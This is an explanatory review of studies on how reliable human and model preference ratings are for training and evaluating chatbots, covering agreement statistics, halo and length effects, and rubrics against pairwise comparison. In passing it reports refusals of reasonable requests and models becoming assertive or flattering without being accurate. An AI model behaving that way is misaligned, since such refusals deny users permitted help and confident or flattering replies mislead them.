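An earlier experiment tested what people respond to when they rate overall quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked it for ten types of error:

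- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims to have opinions or abilities that a chatbot lacks
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations had much smaller effects. Fluency errors had no measurable effect, but they occurred in only about 1% of texts, too few to show how much raters care about fluency.

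Factual errors may have had a small effect on ratings because raters didn't notice them, rather than because raters care little about accuracy. The crowdworkers who checked for errors may also have missed many. If so, many of the texts they marked as accurate were not, which would make factual errors seem to matter less than they do.

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text with the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers scored it lower than the text beside it more than 97% of the time and correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and that this affects how they judge particular faults, which psychologists call a halo effect.

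Checking for errors also changed the overall scores. One group of crowdworkers looked for the ten faults and rated overall quality, while another rated only quality. The first group's quality ratings were more closely correlated with almost every fault. One would expect this if people construct an overall preference from whatever they have just been thinking about.

### Confident replies hide errors

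Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,500 new texts. They gave the models hidden instructions to write confidently, cautiously, simply or in complex language, and had a third group of crowdworkers rate how assertive each text was. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53.

These correlations do not show whether confidence makes a text seem better or whether good texts tend to sound confident. The hidden instructions provide better evidence about factual errors. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed. The table leaves out texts where the model refused the request.

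| Hidden instruction | Texts in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, the same texts in which the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each instruction and say that their labels are not strictly unbiased, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But these limitations could hardly explain the whole difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

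Assertiveness also seemed to hide repetition, which should be easier to spot. Crowdworkers found repetition in 1.2% of assertive texts and the researchers found it in 10.5%, though the second figure is only about six texts.

Hosking and colleagues also found early signs that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2, a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts received similar quality scores. But the models differed in other ways too, so the training may not be the cause.

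### Later tests of tone and style

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looks for the same bias in public preference datasets. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the replies raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, so raters did not favour them. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen replies and 5.02% of rejected ones. The differences were much larger in the scores from a reward model trained on these datasets, which averaged 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for openly confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

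In a separate experiment, 25 people saw how an answer began and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openly confident ones. When the answer they saw began with an expression of doubt, they looked it up about 90% of the time.

Together, these results suggest that raters mark down doubt more than they reward confidence. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that cautious texts got the worst quality scores, while assertive texts scored only slightly better than those written without a special instruction.

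Raters who can't check an answer may reasonably treat hedging as a warning and mark the answer down. When the models in *Relying on the Unreliable* answered multiple-choice questions, 53% of their confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of their hedged ones. Penalizing hedging becomes a problem when a model learns from raters' choices to stop hedging without becoming more accurate.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's preferences with the choices of reward models and of language models used as judges. The reward models differed from people most clearly on vague replies and those full of technical language, and the model judges favoured vague and flattering replies more than people did. Some faults that appear after preference training may therefore come from the reward model rather than the raters.

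### How far the doubt extends

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better. They also say that comparing two replies can be easier than answering a survey question about an abstract issue.

Harm is harder to judge than fluency or repetition. Few raters know enough about nuclear reactors to judge how dangerous a request about them is, and the raters in PluriHarms had to imagine what the chatbot might reply. Anyone who reads a whole conversation can usually tell if the chatbot keeps saying the same thing. The PluriHarms results therefore can't show how often people lack a real preference when they judge repetition or fluency.

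The greeting examples from PRISM are more relevant to ordinary conversation. Today's leading models rarely write broken sentences or get stuck in loops, so raters often have to choose between two good replies. Many may have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an "unsure" option and not penalising them for using it.

There is also evidence that ratings contain real preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a survey in which PRISM participants said, before their conversations, how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity. At first sight, the survey answers seemed to have little to do with the ratings. People who valued a quality did not favour replies that scored higher on an automated measure of it, and ratings were at least as closely linked to features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and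 formatting.

But computer measures of a quality like factuality are crude. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who valued a quality did tend to favour the models that others thought were strong in it. This would be surprising if most of the ratings were arbitrary. Li, Mire and colleagues also found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings, though some of the gain could come from learning how each person uses the scale.

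Inattention, rather than non-attitudes, could explain many of the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording. However, a rater can pass an attention check and still skim a dull exchange a few minutes later. The difference may not matter much to a developer, who can learn little about what a person wants from either a careless rating or a non-attitude.

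A second objection is that checking for all this costs too much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a project paying $5,000 for 10,000 ratings could repeat 5% of them for another $250. They call it an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

Developers also can't learn from repeated ratings that raters trust a confident tone or interpret "helpful" differently. Saphra and colleagues recommend measuring what people can do with a text instead of asking how good it is. Machine translation researchers have counted the corrections a translator has to make and tested whether readers can answer questions about a translation. Developers could similarly test a chatbot's usefulness by checking whether people complete a task correctly with its help. Enjoyment is harder to test this way because the person's own judgment is a large part of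 what developers want to measure.

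## How often raters agree, and whether written criteria help

The early preference-training projects all measured how often people picked the same text, but they compared different groups of people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared the researchers' choices with one another's and with those of hired raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did the same. In 2022, the InstructGPT researchers compared hired raters with each other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers.

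| Project | What people chose | Whose choices were compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | The most positive of four continuations | Researchers and hired raters | 38% |
| OpenAI, 2019 | The best of four summaries | Researchers and hired raters | 46% |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Both of the above | Researchers and other researchers | About 60% |
| OpenAI, 2020 | The better of two summaries | Researchers and hired raters | 77% |
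| OpenAI, 2020 | The better of two summaries | Researchers and other researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | The better of two replies | Hired raters and other hired raters | 72.6% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | The better of two replies | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |

The 2019 agreement figures are much lower than the later ones, partly because people were choosing among four texts instead of two. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. If people choose each option equally often, 60% agreement with four options gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.47, and 73% agreement with two options gives 0.46. By this measure, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about as well in 2019 as in 2020.

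These researchers had designed the task and written the instructions, so they can hardly have misunderstood the task, but they still chose different summaries about a quarter of the time. Anthropic's agreement rate was lower, probably because its researchers, unlike OpenAI's, did not filter crowdworkers by how well they agreed.

### Figures from recent studies

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had language models play the human side of conversations with eight chatbots in six languages. Annotators with a background in linguistics then judged whether the chatbot had shown each of eight faults, such as being unsafe, irrelevant or repetitive. Four of the languages had two annotators each, so agreement could be measured on 400 conversations. The annotators gave the same answer over 89% of the time on average. Agreement was above 95% for unsafe and factually wrong replies, but only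 about 74% for repetitiveness.

The annotators behind that last figure had to decide whether the chatbot repeated a point "unnecessarily" and "in a way that adds no value". This is harder than counting repeated phrases, which a computer can do. Two people can count the same three mentions of a restaurant and disagree about whether the third was a useful reminder.

Other recent studies concern long documents, because developers now find their quality hardest to measure. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert choices between pairs of research reports written by language models. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank reports that six systems had written in answer to scientific questions. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues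 (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge legal documents written by a language model, either by comparing two documents or by scoring one against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) ran a smaller check in *PairPref*, a test of whether chatbots know when to apply something they remember about a user. Two annotators marked which of four candidate replies would be acceptable in each situation.

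| Study | Items and raters | What they judged | Agreement | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonça and colleagues | 400 chatbot conversations, two annotators each | Eight faults, present or absent | Over 89% on average | Not possible |
| Lv and colleagues | 5,651 pairs of research reports, three experts each | Overall preference | 71.4%, kappa 0.43 | Not allowed |
| Hwang and colleagues | 600 pairs of scientific reports, two experts each | Overall preference | 55.0% | Allowed, and a tie against a winner counts as disagreement |
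| Yang and colleagues | Pairs of legal documents, 11 to 23 lawyers for each task and pair of quality levels | Overall preference | 55.3% | Not allowed |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal documents that more than one lawyer scored | Total score under a rubric | Reliability 0.44 | Equal scores possible |
| Lu and colleagues | 1,580 candidate replies, two annotators | Acceptable or not | 87.7%, kappa 0.73 | Not possible, and uncertain cases left out |

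Much of the spread in this table comes from how the researchers set up the task and counted agreement, so the table does not establish that chatbot conversations have a clear standard of quality and legal documents have almost none.

The 55.3% agreement figure for lawyers is the clearest case. Yang and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each document at each of three quality levels, and gave different lawyers different versions. Two lawyers "agreed" if both preferred, say, the excellent level to the good one, although they had usually read different documents. The lawyers preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of preferring it, two of them would agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 56% of cases. The reported figure therefore adds almost no information to the 66.9%, and doesn't measure how often two lawyers would choose the same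 document from the same pair. Only three of the comparisons involved lawyers judging the same pair.

### Ties and close contests

Hwang and colleagues let experts declare a tie. If one expert preferred report A and another thought A and B equally good, the researchers counted a disagreement, just as if the second expert had preferred B. They say that giving half credit for such cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. The 82.9% makes sense if these cases got full credit, which would mean the experts named opposite winners in 17.1% of pairs.

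On that reading, Hwang and colleagues' experts look much more like those in the study by Lv and colleagues, who had to pick a winner. When both of Hwang and colleagues' experts picked a winner, they would have agreed at most 55/(55 + 17.1) = 76% of the time, and less often if some of the 55% were shared ties. The option to call a tie could explain most of the apparent gap between 55.0% and 71.4%.

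Lv and colleagues did not allow ties because experts in pilot studies declared them mostly on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. But without ties, experts who think two reports are equally good still have to pick one, so whether their votes match is partly luck.

Agreement also depends on how different the competing systems are. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their figure for subsets of the six systems:

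| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best three | 57.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |

The same experts, with the same instructions, agree on 55% or 73% of pairs depending on which systems they compare. The researchers used the experts' own rankings to identify the best and worst systems, which biases agreement upwards for the most different pair, but probably not by the full 18 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues list other benchmarks of research reports for comparison. Agreement ranges from 68% to 84% in those with three or four systems, but one with seven systems has a kappa of 0.87, so adding systems doesn't always lower agreement.

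Lv and colleagues deliberately made the experts' task hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question. Pairing a good report with an obviously weak one would have produced higher agreement among the same experts, but it would have taught a model little about finer differences.

In Lv and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. With two options chosen about equally often, two experts agreed on about 75% of the pairs of law reports and 67% of the pairs of arts reports. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to claims about law being easier to verify and the arts being more subjective. That is plausible, but the arts reports in each pair may also have been closer in quality, and the study does not separate these explanations.

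### When nearly every answer is the same

Modern chatbots rarely write broken sentences, so raters who check for fluency will say yes almost every time. Suppose two raters each call 95 out of 100 replies fluent, and give the same answer on 92. If they had handed out their answers at random, they would both say "fluent" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both say "not fluent" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

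kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

Both numbers are correct. Both raters judge 91 replies fluent and one not fluent, and each objects to four replies that the other accepts. They therefore agree on only one of the nine replies that either of them objects to. The 92% is how often they give the same answer. The 0.16 reflects how poorly they agree about which replies are faulty, which a developer needs to know to fix the faults.

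In a study by Lu and colleagues, two annotators judged whether 400 requests to a chatbot were natural and could be answered. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six, but no request was rejected by both. They agreed 97.75% of the time, yet kappa was −0.01, slightly worse than chance. The same pair also judged whether a remembered preference should apply in each situation, a task where both answers were common. Their raw agreement was only 1.5 percentage points higher, at 99.25%, but kappa was nearly perfect at 0.985.

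This makes the high figures in *MEDAL* harder to interpret. If two annotators each flagged 2% of conversations as unsafe at random, they would agree on 96% of them, so a rate above 95% could in principle mean very little. Mendonça and colleagues also used one annotator's flags to predict the other's and measured success on the faults alone, ignoring the conversations that both had passed. The annotators did well on this measure for every fault, and better than the best language model for all but one.

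The opposite problem arose when the annotators rated how human-like the simulated users were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.26, although 98% of conversations scored 4 or 5, even counting the lower rating where there were two. The annotators agreed that nearly all the conversations passed and differed over whether each deserved a 4 or a 5, so the low alpha doesn't suggest, as it usually would, that they had different ideas of what "human-like" means.

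The agreement rate also depends on what researchers count as one judgment. In *PairPref*, the annotators gave the same verdict on 87.7% of individual replies. But they picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations, because disagreeing on just one of the four replies makes the sets different.

### Filtering raises the figure

Quality checks such as the control question in ACUTE-EVAL can raise measured agreement, because they remove raters who differ from the rest.

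Lv and colleagues describe their checks in unusual detail. Before starting, each expert judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of them. During the project, 5% of the pairs in each batch had known labels, and an expert who fell below 80% on these had to stop and retrain. The researchers reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4. They also discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth vote.

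The 80% threshold is demanding if the practice pairs were as hard as the real ones. The final experts matched each other 71.4% of the time, and an expert who matched the researchers at that rate would have only about a 28% chance of passing. The practice pairs may well have been easier.

Dropping disputed items raises measured agreement even more directly. All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of these pairs, and they split two to one in the rest. Dropping half of the split pairs would have raised agreement from about 72% to 82% without any expert changing an answer.

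NVIDIA filtered ratings by agreement when it built HelpSteer2, a dataset released in 2024. At least three annotators scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When they disagreed strongly, NVIDIA collected more scores. The researchers then averaged the three scores that were most alike. They later collected direct comparisons of the same replies and filtered those in a similar way.

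Keeping the three most similar answers protects the average from one careless annotator, but it also inflates the agreement figure. If five raters each choose between two replies by tossing a coin, at least three will always pick the same reply, so keeping the three most similar votes produces 100% agreement. An agreement figure for filtered data is therefore informative only alongside the figure for the unfiltered data.

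### Agreement as a ceiling

Researchers sometimes use the agreement rate as a limit on how well any model could predict raters' choices. Lv and colleagues trained a model whose scores matched the experts' majority choice 65.7% of the time. They call 71.4% a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

Whether 71.4% is the limit depends on why the experts disagreed. If they all recognised the better report in 42.8% of pairs and tossed coins for the rest, two experts would agree on that 42.8% plus half of the remaining 57.2%, which is 71.4%. Because coin tosses can't be predicted, the best possible model would also match the majority 71.4% of the time.

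If every pair instead has a better report and each expert identifies it 82.7% of the time, two experts would again agree in 0.827² + 0.173² = 71.4% of cases. But a majority of three would be right 92% of the time, so a model that always picked the better report would match the majority in 92% of pairs. The two cases also produce the same share of unanimous votes. The model could therefore be close to its limit or more than 25 percentage points below it, and no calculation from these agreement figures can show which.

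### Imposing a standard or asking for an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive instructions, under which annotators apply a standard someone else has chosen, from descriptive instructions, under which they give their own view. An instruction to mark down any reply longer than 200 words is prescriptive, while "Which reply would you rather receive?" is descriptive.

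In one experiment, separate groups labeled the same social media posts as hateful or not. One group gave their own opinion, another applied detailed guidelines, and a third had only a short definition of hate speech. Raters with the detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than those who gave their own opinion, but raters with the short definition agreed no better.

Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to choose one of the two kinds of instructions before collecting data, and say that mixing them causes trouble.

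Studies of chatbot quality often mix them. Hwang and colleagues told experts to use their own preferences when ranking reports, which is descriptive. Lv and colleagues also asked for an overall preference, and set no weights for the qualities involved because they wanted to capture how people trade them off. But they also defined four qualities and trained the experts on the researchers' labels. In close calls, experts were to put answering the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. The 71.4% therefore reflects both what the experts liked and how well they had learned this order.

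### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JUDGMENTBENCH* offers the most direct comparison of the two methods, because the same lawyers used both. The 30 tasks came from commercial practice, such as drafting a closing checklist or identifying the weaknesses in an opponent's motion. For each task, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels, by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. Each lawyer then either compared three documents in pairs or scored each one against a rubric. Legal experts wrote a rubric for every task, with two to 26 criteria that added points for required content or deducted them for faults.

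The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels.

| Measure | Comparing two documents | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level won, in single judgments | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time for each evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

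Comparisons did better on all three measures. The difference in the second row looks so large because pooling magnifies a modest tendency. Each pair of levels received about 17 judgments per task. If each lawyer has a 67% chance of preferring the higher level, a majority of 17 will prefer it about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores did not help in the same way. Even after averaging, the higher level scored better in only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on the pair of levels, where guessing would give 50%.

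The individual criteria help explain why. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, both got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The higher-level document got more points in 13% to 14% of these comparisons and fewer in 11% to 12%. In five rubrics they examined closely, most of the criteria were about completeness. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a filing deadline, a memo that gives only the date gets the same point as one that explains the consequences of missing it.

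A simple explanation for much of this result is document length. The model wrote more when told to be excellent, and the document from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. A lawyer who always picked the longer document would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly without reading either one. The result could also mean that lawyers recognise good legal work but find it hard to list what makes it good.

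To test this, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent document but had the model rewrite the lower-level document paired with it, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. After the change, these lawyers preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

Yang and colleagues split the original preference into two parts, on the assumption that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

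0.5 + quality + length = 0.703
0.5 + quality − length = 0.437

Solving these gives 0.133 for length and 0.070 for everything else, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents was associated with length. If the documents were equally long, the lawyers would prefer the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different documents and rubric scores may also depend on length. The 0.070 estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.132.

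Preferring longer legal memos isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may cover an exception that matters to the client, and the model may have added useful analysis when asked to write more. But so much of the effect reverses with the word count that it is hard to argue that comparisons capture a subtle professional judgment. Another reason for doubt is that lawyers with at least 20 years in practice preferred the higher level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. The more experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by long documents, although there were only seven of them and three in the less experienced group.

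Language models acting as judges show the same pattern more strongly. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, chose the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons but gave it the higher score only 46.5% of the time with a rubric, counting equal scores as half.

A 2025 paper by Tripathi and colleagues, *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, suggests a reason. They added superficial features that model judges like, such as a confident tone, to weaker answers. This reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each separately. Seeing two answers together makes small differences easier to notice, including differences that shouldn't matter. The experiment used models as judges, so it doesn't show that people are misled as often, but the lawyers'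 response to length is consistent with the result.

### Shared quality or shared instructions

Aroyo and Welty found that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without raising quality. Raters may all give a point for "includes an example" but still disagree about whether the example helped.

The rubric scores in *JUDGMENTBENCH* had a reliability of 0.44 where more than one lawyer had scored the same document, which Yang and colleagues call moderate agreement. But the scores did not identify very well which documents lawyers preferred when they had no rubric. Almost no two lawyers compared the same pair of documents, so the study doesn't show whether the rubrics made them agree more than they would have without one.

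A better test is whether scores based on the written criteria predict the choices of people who have never seen those criteria. Lv and colleagues did something similar with the pairs of reports they had set aside for testing. A language model scored both reports in each pair against various sets of criteria, and the researchers counted how often the higher-scoring report was the one most experts had chosen.

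| Source of the criteria | Matched the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| General criteria for reports, written by people | 48.8% |
| Criteria that GPT-5 wrote for each question | 60.8% |
| Criteria for each question, from a model trained partly on experts' choices | 65.7% |

The general criteria predicted experts' choices no better than chance. Even if they describe real virtues, they can't separate two good reports that both have them. Criteria written for the particular question did better, and the best came from a model that had learned from experts' choices which criteria tend to favour the report they prefer. So written criteria can capture part of what experts agree on, at least when the criteria are derived from experts' preferences and checked against new ones. The language model that did the scoring may have made mistakes, so people applying the same criteria could do better or worse.

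Raters using the same good criteria may still weigh them differently. Hwang and colleagues had experts score reports on relevance, coverage and citation quality, then rank them overall. One expert's rankings most closely followed their scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. Each expert judged at most ten sets of three reports in this part of the study, mostly on different questions, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

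Developers can decide in advance how much each criterion counts, as LaMDA's did, or leave that to each rater by asking for comparisons between replies. HelpSteer2 collected both scores and comparisons for the same replies. Neither was clearly better for training reward models, and combining them gave the best results.

Different groups of raters can still rank systems the same way, as the crowdworkers and experts did in Jha's study. In *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), crowdworkers and university volunteers rated different sets of stories for fluency, coherence and interest, and both groups rated an early version of GPT-3 well above the older story-writing models. That much agreement may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two very different models to release. Preference-based fine-tuning needs more agreement, because the model learns from raters' choices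 between individual replies.

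## What raters disagree about, and whether their choices are stable

Raters who choose opposite replies may have made mistakes, may like different things, or may have understood the question differently. If the mistakes are random, raters should contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. If their tastes differ, each rater should keep making the same choice. Raters who understand the question differently should also make stable choices, but they should disagree less once the question is clear.

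Real raters probably do all of this at once, so it helps to measure how much of their disagreement is stable. Suppose each rater has some probability of choosing reply A whenever they see a particular pair. Then, for that pair,

rate at which raters repeat their own choice − rate at which two raters agree = 2 × variance of that probability across raters

If half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, the variance in this rate across raters is 0.09. Raters repeat their own choice 70% of the time on average, while two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time, a gap of 18 percentage points. If every rater chose A 60% of the time, both figures would be 52%.

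The calculation can't separate a rater's taste from a mistake the rater makes consistently, and it requires several people to judge the same pairs twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same reply twice. Most evidence about the causes of disagreement therefore comes from studying the replies.

### Ten reasons for splitting over a reply

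*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two public datasets. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of replies and could call a tie or rate one reply slightly or significantly better. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each reply an overall score on a five-point scale. The researchers treated a one-point difference between two replies as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They also included the heavily disputed pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its release.

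A pair of replies counts as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other.

Ordinary mistakes could produce the larger figures even if annotators had the same tastes, because a single dissenter is enough for a pair to count as a disagreement. Suppose one reply is always better and each annotator picks it 88% of the time. Leaving ties and the filter aside, at least one of four annotators would dissent in 40% of pairs. With three annotators who are each right 91% of the time, the figure would be 25%. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as mistakes over close calls,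 but they could still arise when one annotator spots a serious falsehood and another misses it.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement, and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
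| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

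In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's preference. Neither reply is wrong, and one annotator could easily find the first thorough while another finds it tiresome.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. Their examples make this plausible, but their table can't establish it. The "errors" in the table are faults in the replies, such as false statements, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The replies don't show whether an annotator clicked the wrong button or skimmed the text, and none of the ten categories covers those mistakes. Someone looking for a cause of disagreement in two replies will also nearly always find a difference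 in length or layout, whether or not it influenced anyone. Labeling pairs on which annotators agreed would be a useful check. If 40% of those also differed noticeably in length, length would explain much less of the disagreement.

The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Kappa for the full set of causes each researcher assigned to a pair was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave credit for partly matching sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The percentages also seem to come from samples of 50 or 100 pairs per dataset, so a figure near 40% could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low.

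The causes of disagreement also depend on what users ask. MultiPref draws some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why its annotators often disagreed about refusals and HelpSteer2's hardly ever did. A developer whose users mostly want recipes and poems would find yet another mix of causes.

### When raters answer different questions

About a fifth of the diverging pairs in each dataset involved an unclear request. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one reply, the model introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while in the other it displayed a command prompt, as the real program would. An annotator who expects a description and one who expects a simulation will choose differently even if they have the same standards for each. They might well have agreed if the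 user had specified which to provide.

Researchers have asked annotators to explain their labels in textual inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that when annotators chose different labels, it was often because they had judged the truth of different parts of the content, in effect answering different questions. Labels varied even on 12 items that had received full agreement in an earlier dataset. In about 13% of cases, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently, which would still raise the measured agreement rate.

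*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted such explanations into categories of reasoning. When two annotators' explanations fell into the same category, the annotators had very likely chosen the same label. We would expect this if disagreement came from reading the question differently, since people who read it the same way should mostly give the same answer. But people may also fit their explanation to a label they have already chosen, which would produce the same pattern.

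A stronger test would clarify the question and ask the same people again. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people given detailed guidelines agreed more, but each set of instructions went to a different group. To run the stronger test on chatbot replies, researchers would need to specify what the user meant without also specifying how long or formal a good reply should be.

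### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

Personal taste matters much more in judging fiction than in judging answers to a question about databases. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without that kind of training, with GPT-5 matched against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Without knowing which model had written which story, the students chose the better one overall and on five separate qualities. They could not call a tie.

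| What readers judged | How often two readers agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.186 |
| Emotional effect | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.061 |
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.037 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.018 |
| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 |

The average alpha was 0.070, barely above chance. An earlier study that used the same five qualities found much more agreement, but its stories ranged from human writing to the output of weak models. The average score from five readers had a reliability of 0.60 in that study, compared with about 0.27 in this one. Readers who can tell a good story from a bad one may still have no shared standard for choosing between two competent ones.

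The researchers argue that the readers disagreed because they had different standards, not because they answered carelessly. They base this partly on the fact that all seven chose the same story in three of the 60 pairs, which suggests that they could agree when one story was clearly better. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If all seven chose at random, they would agree on one pair in 64 on average, so 60 pairs would produce about one unanimous vote by chance, and three or more about 7% of the time.

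They also fitted a logistic regression for each reader to estimate how much each of the five qualities raises the probability that the reader prefers a story overall. Two readers relied most on engagement and authenticity. Two others gave fairly high weight to many of the qualities, including empathy. For six of the seven readers, the kappa between their overall choice and the quality that best matched it was between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers say random answers would not produce these values.

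But readers answered all six questions about a pair on the same page, so someone who picked a story on a whim and then credited it with engagement and authenticity would also look consistent. It is also difficult to estimate five weights from 60 choices, especially when the qualities tend to occur together, and the researchers call their groupings of readers exploratory.

Each reader's votes across all the pairs are better evidence. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 36.7%. With 60 choices each, that gap is about five standard errors, far too large to be chance. Since the readers did not know the models' names, they must have been responding to something in the writing. One possibility is sentence length. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the reasoning model's story tended to win more votes when its sentences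 were shorter than its rival's.

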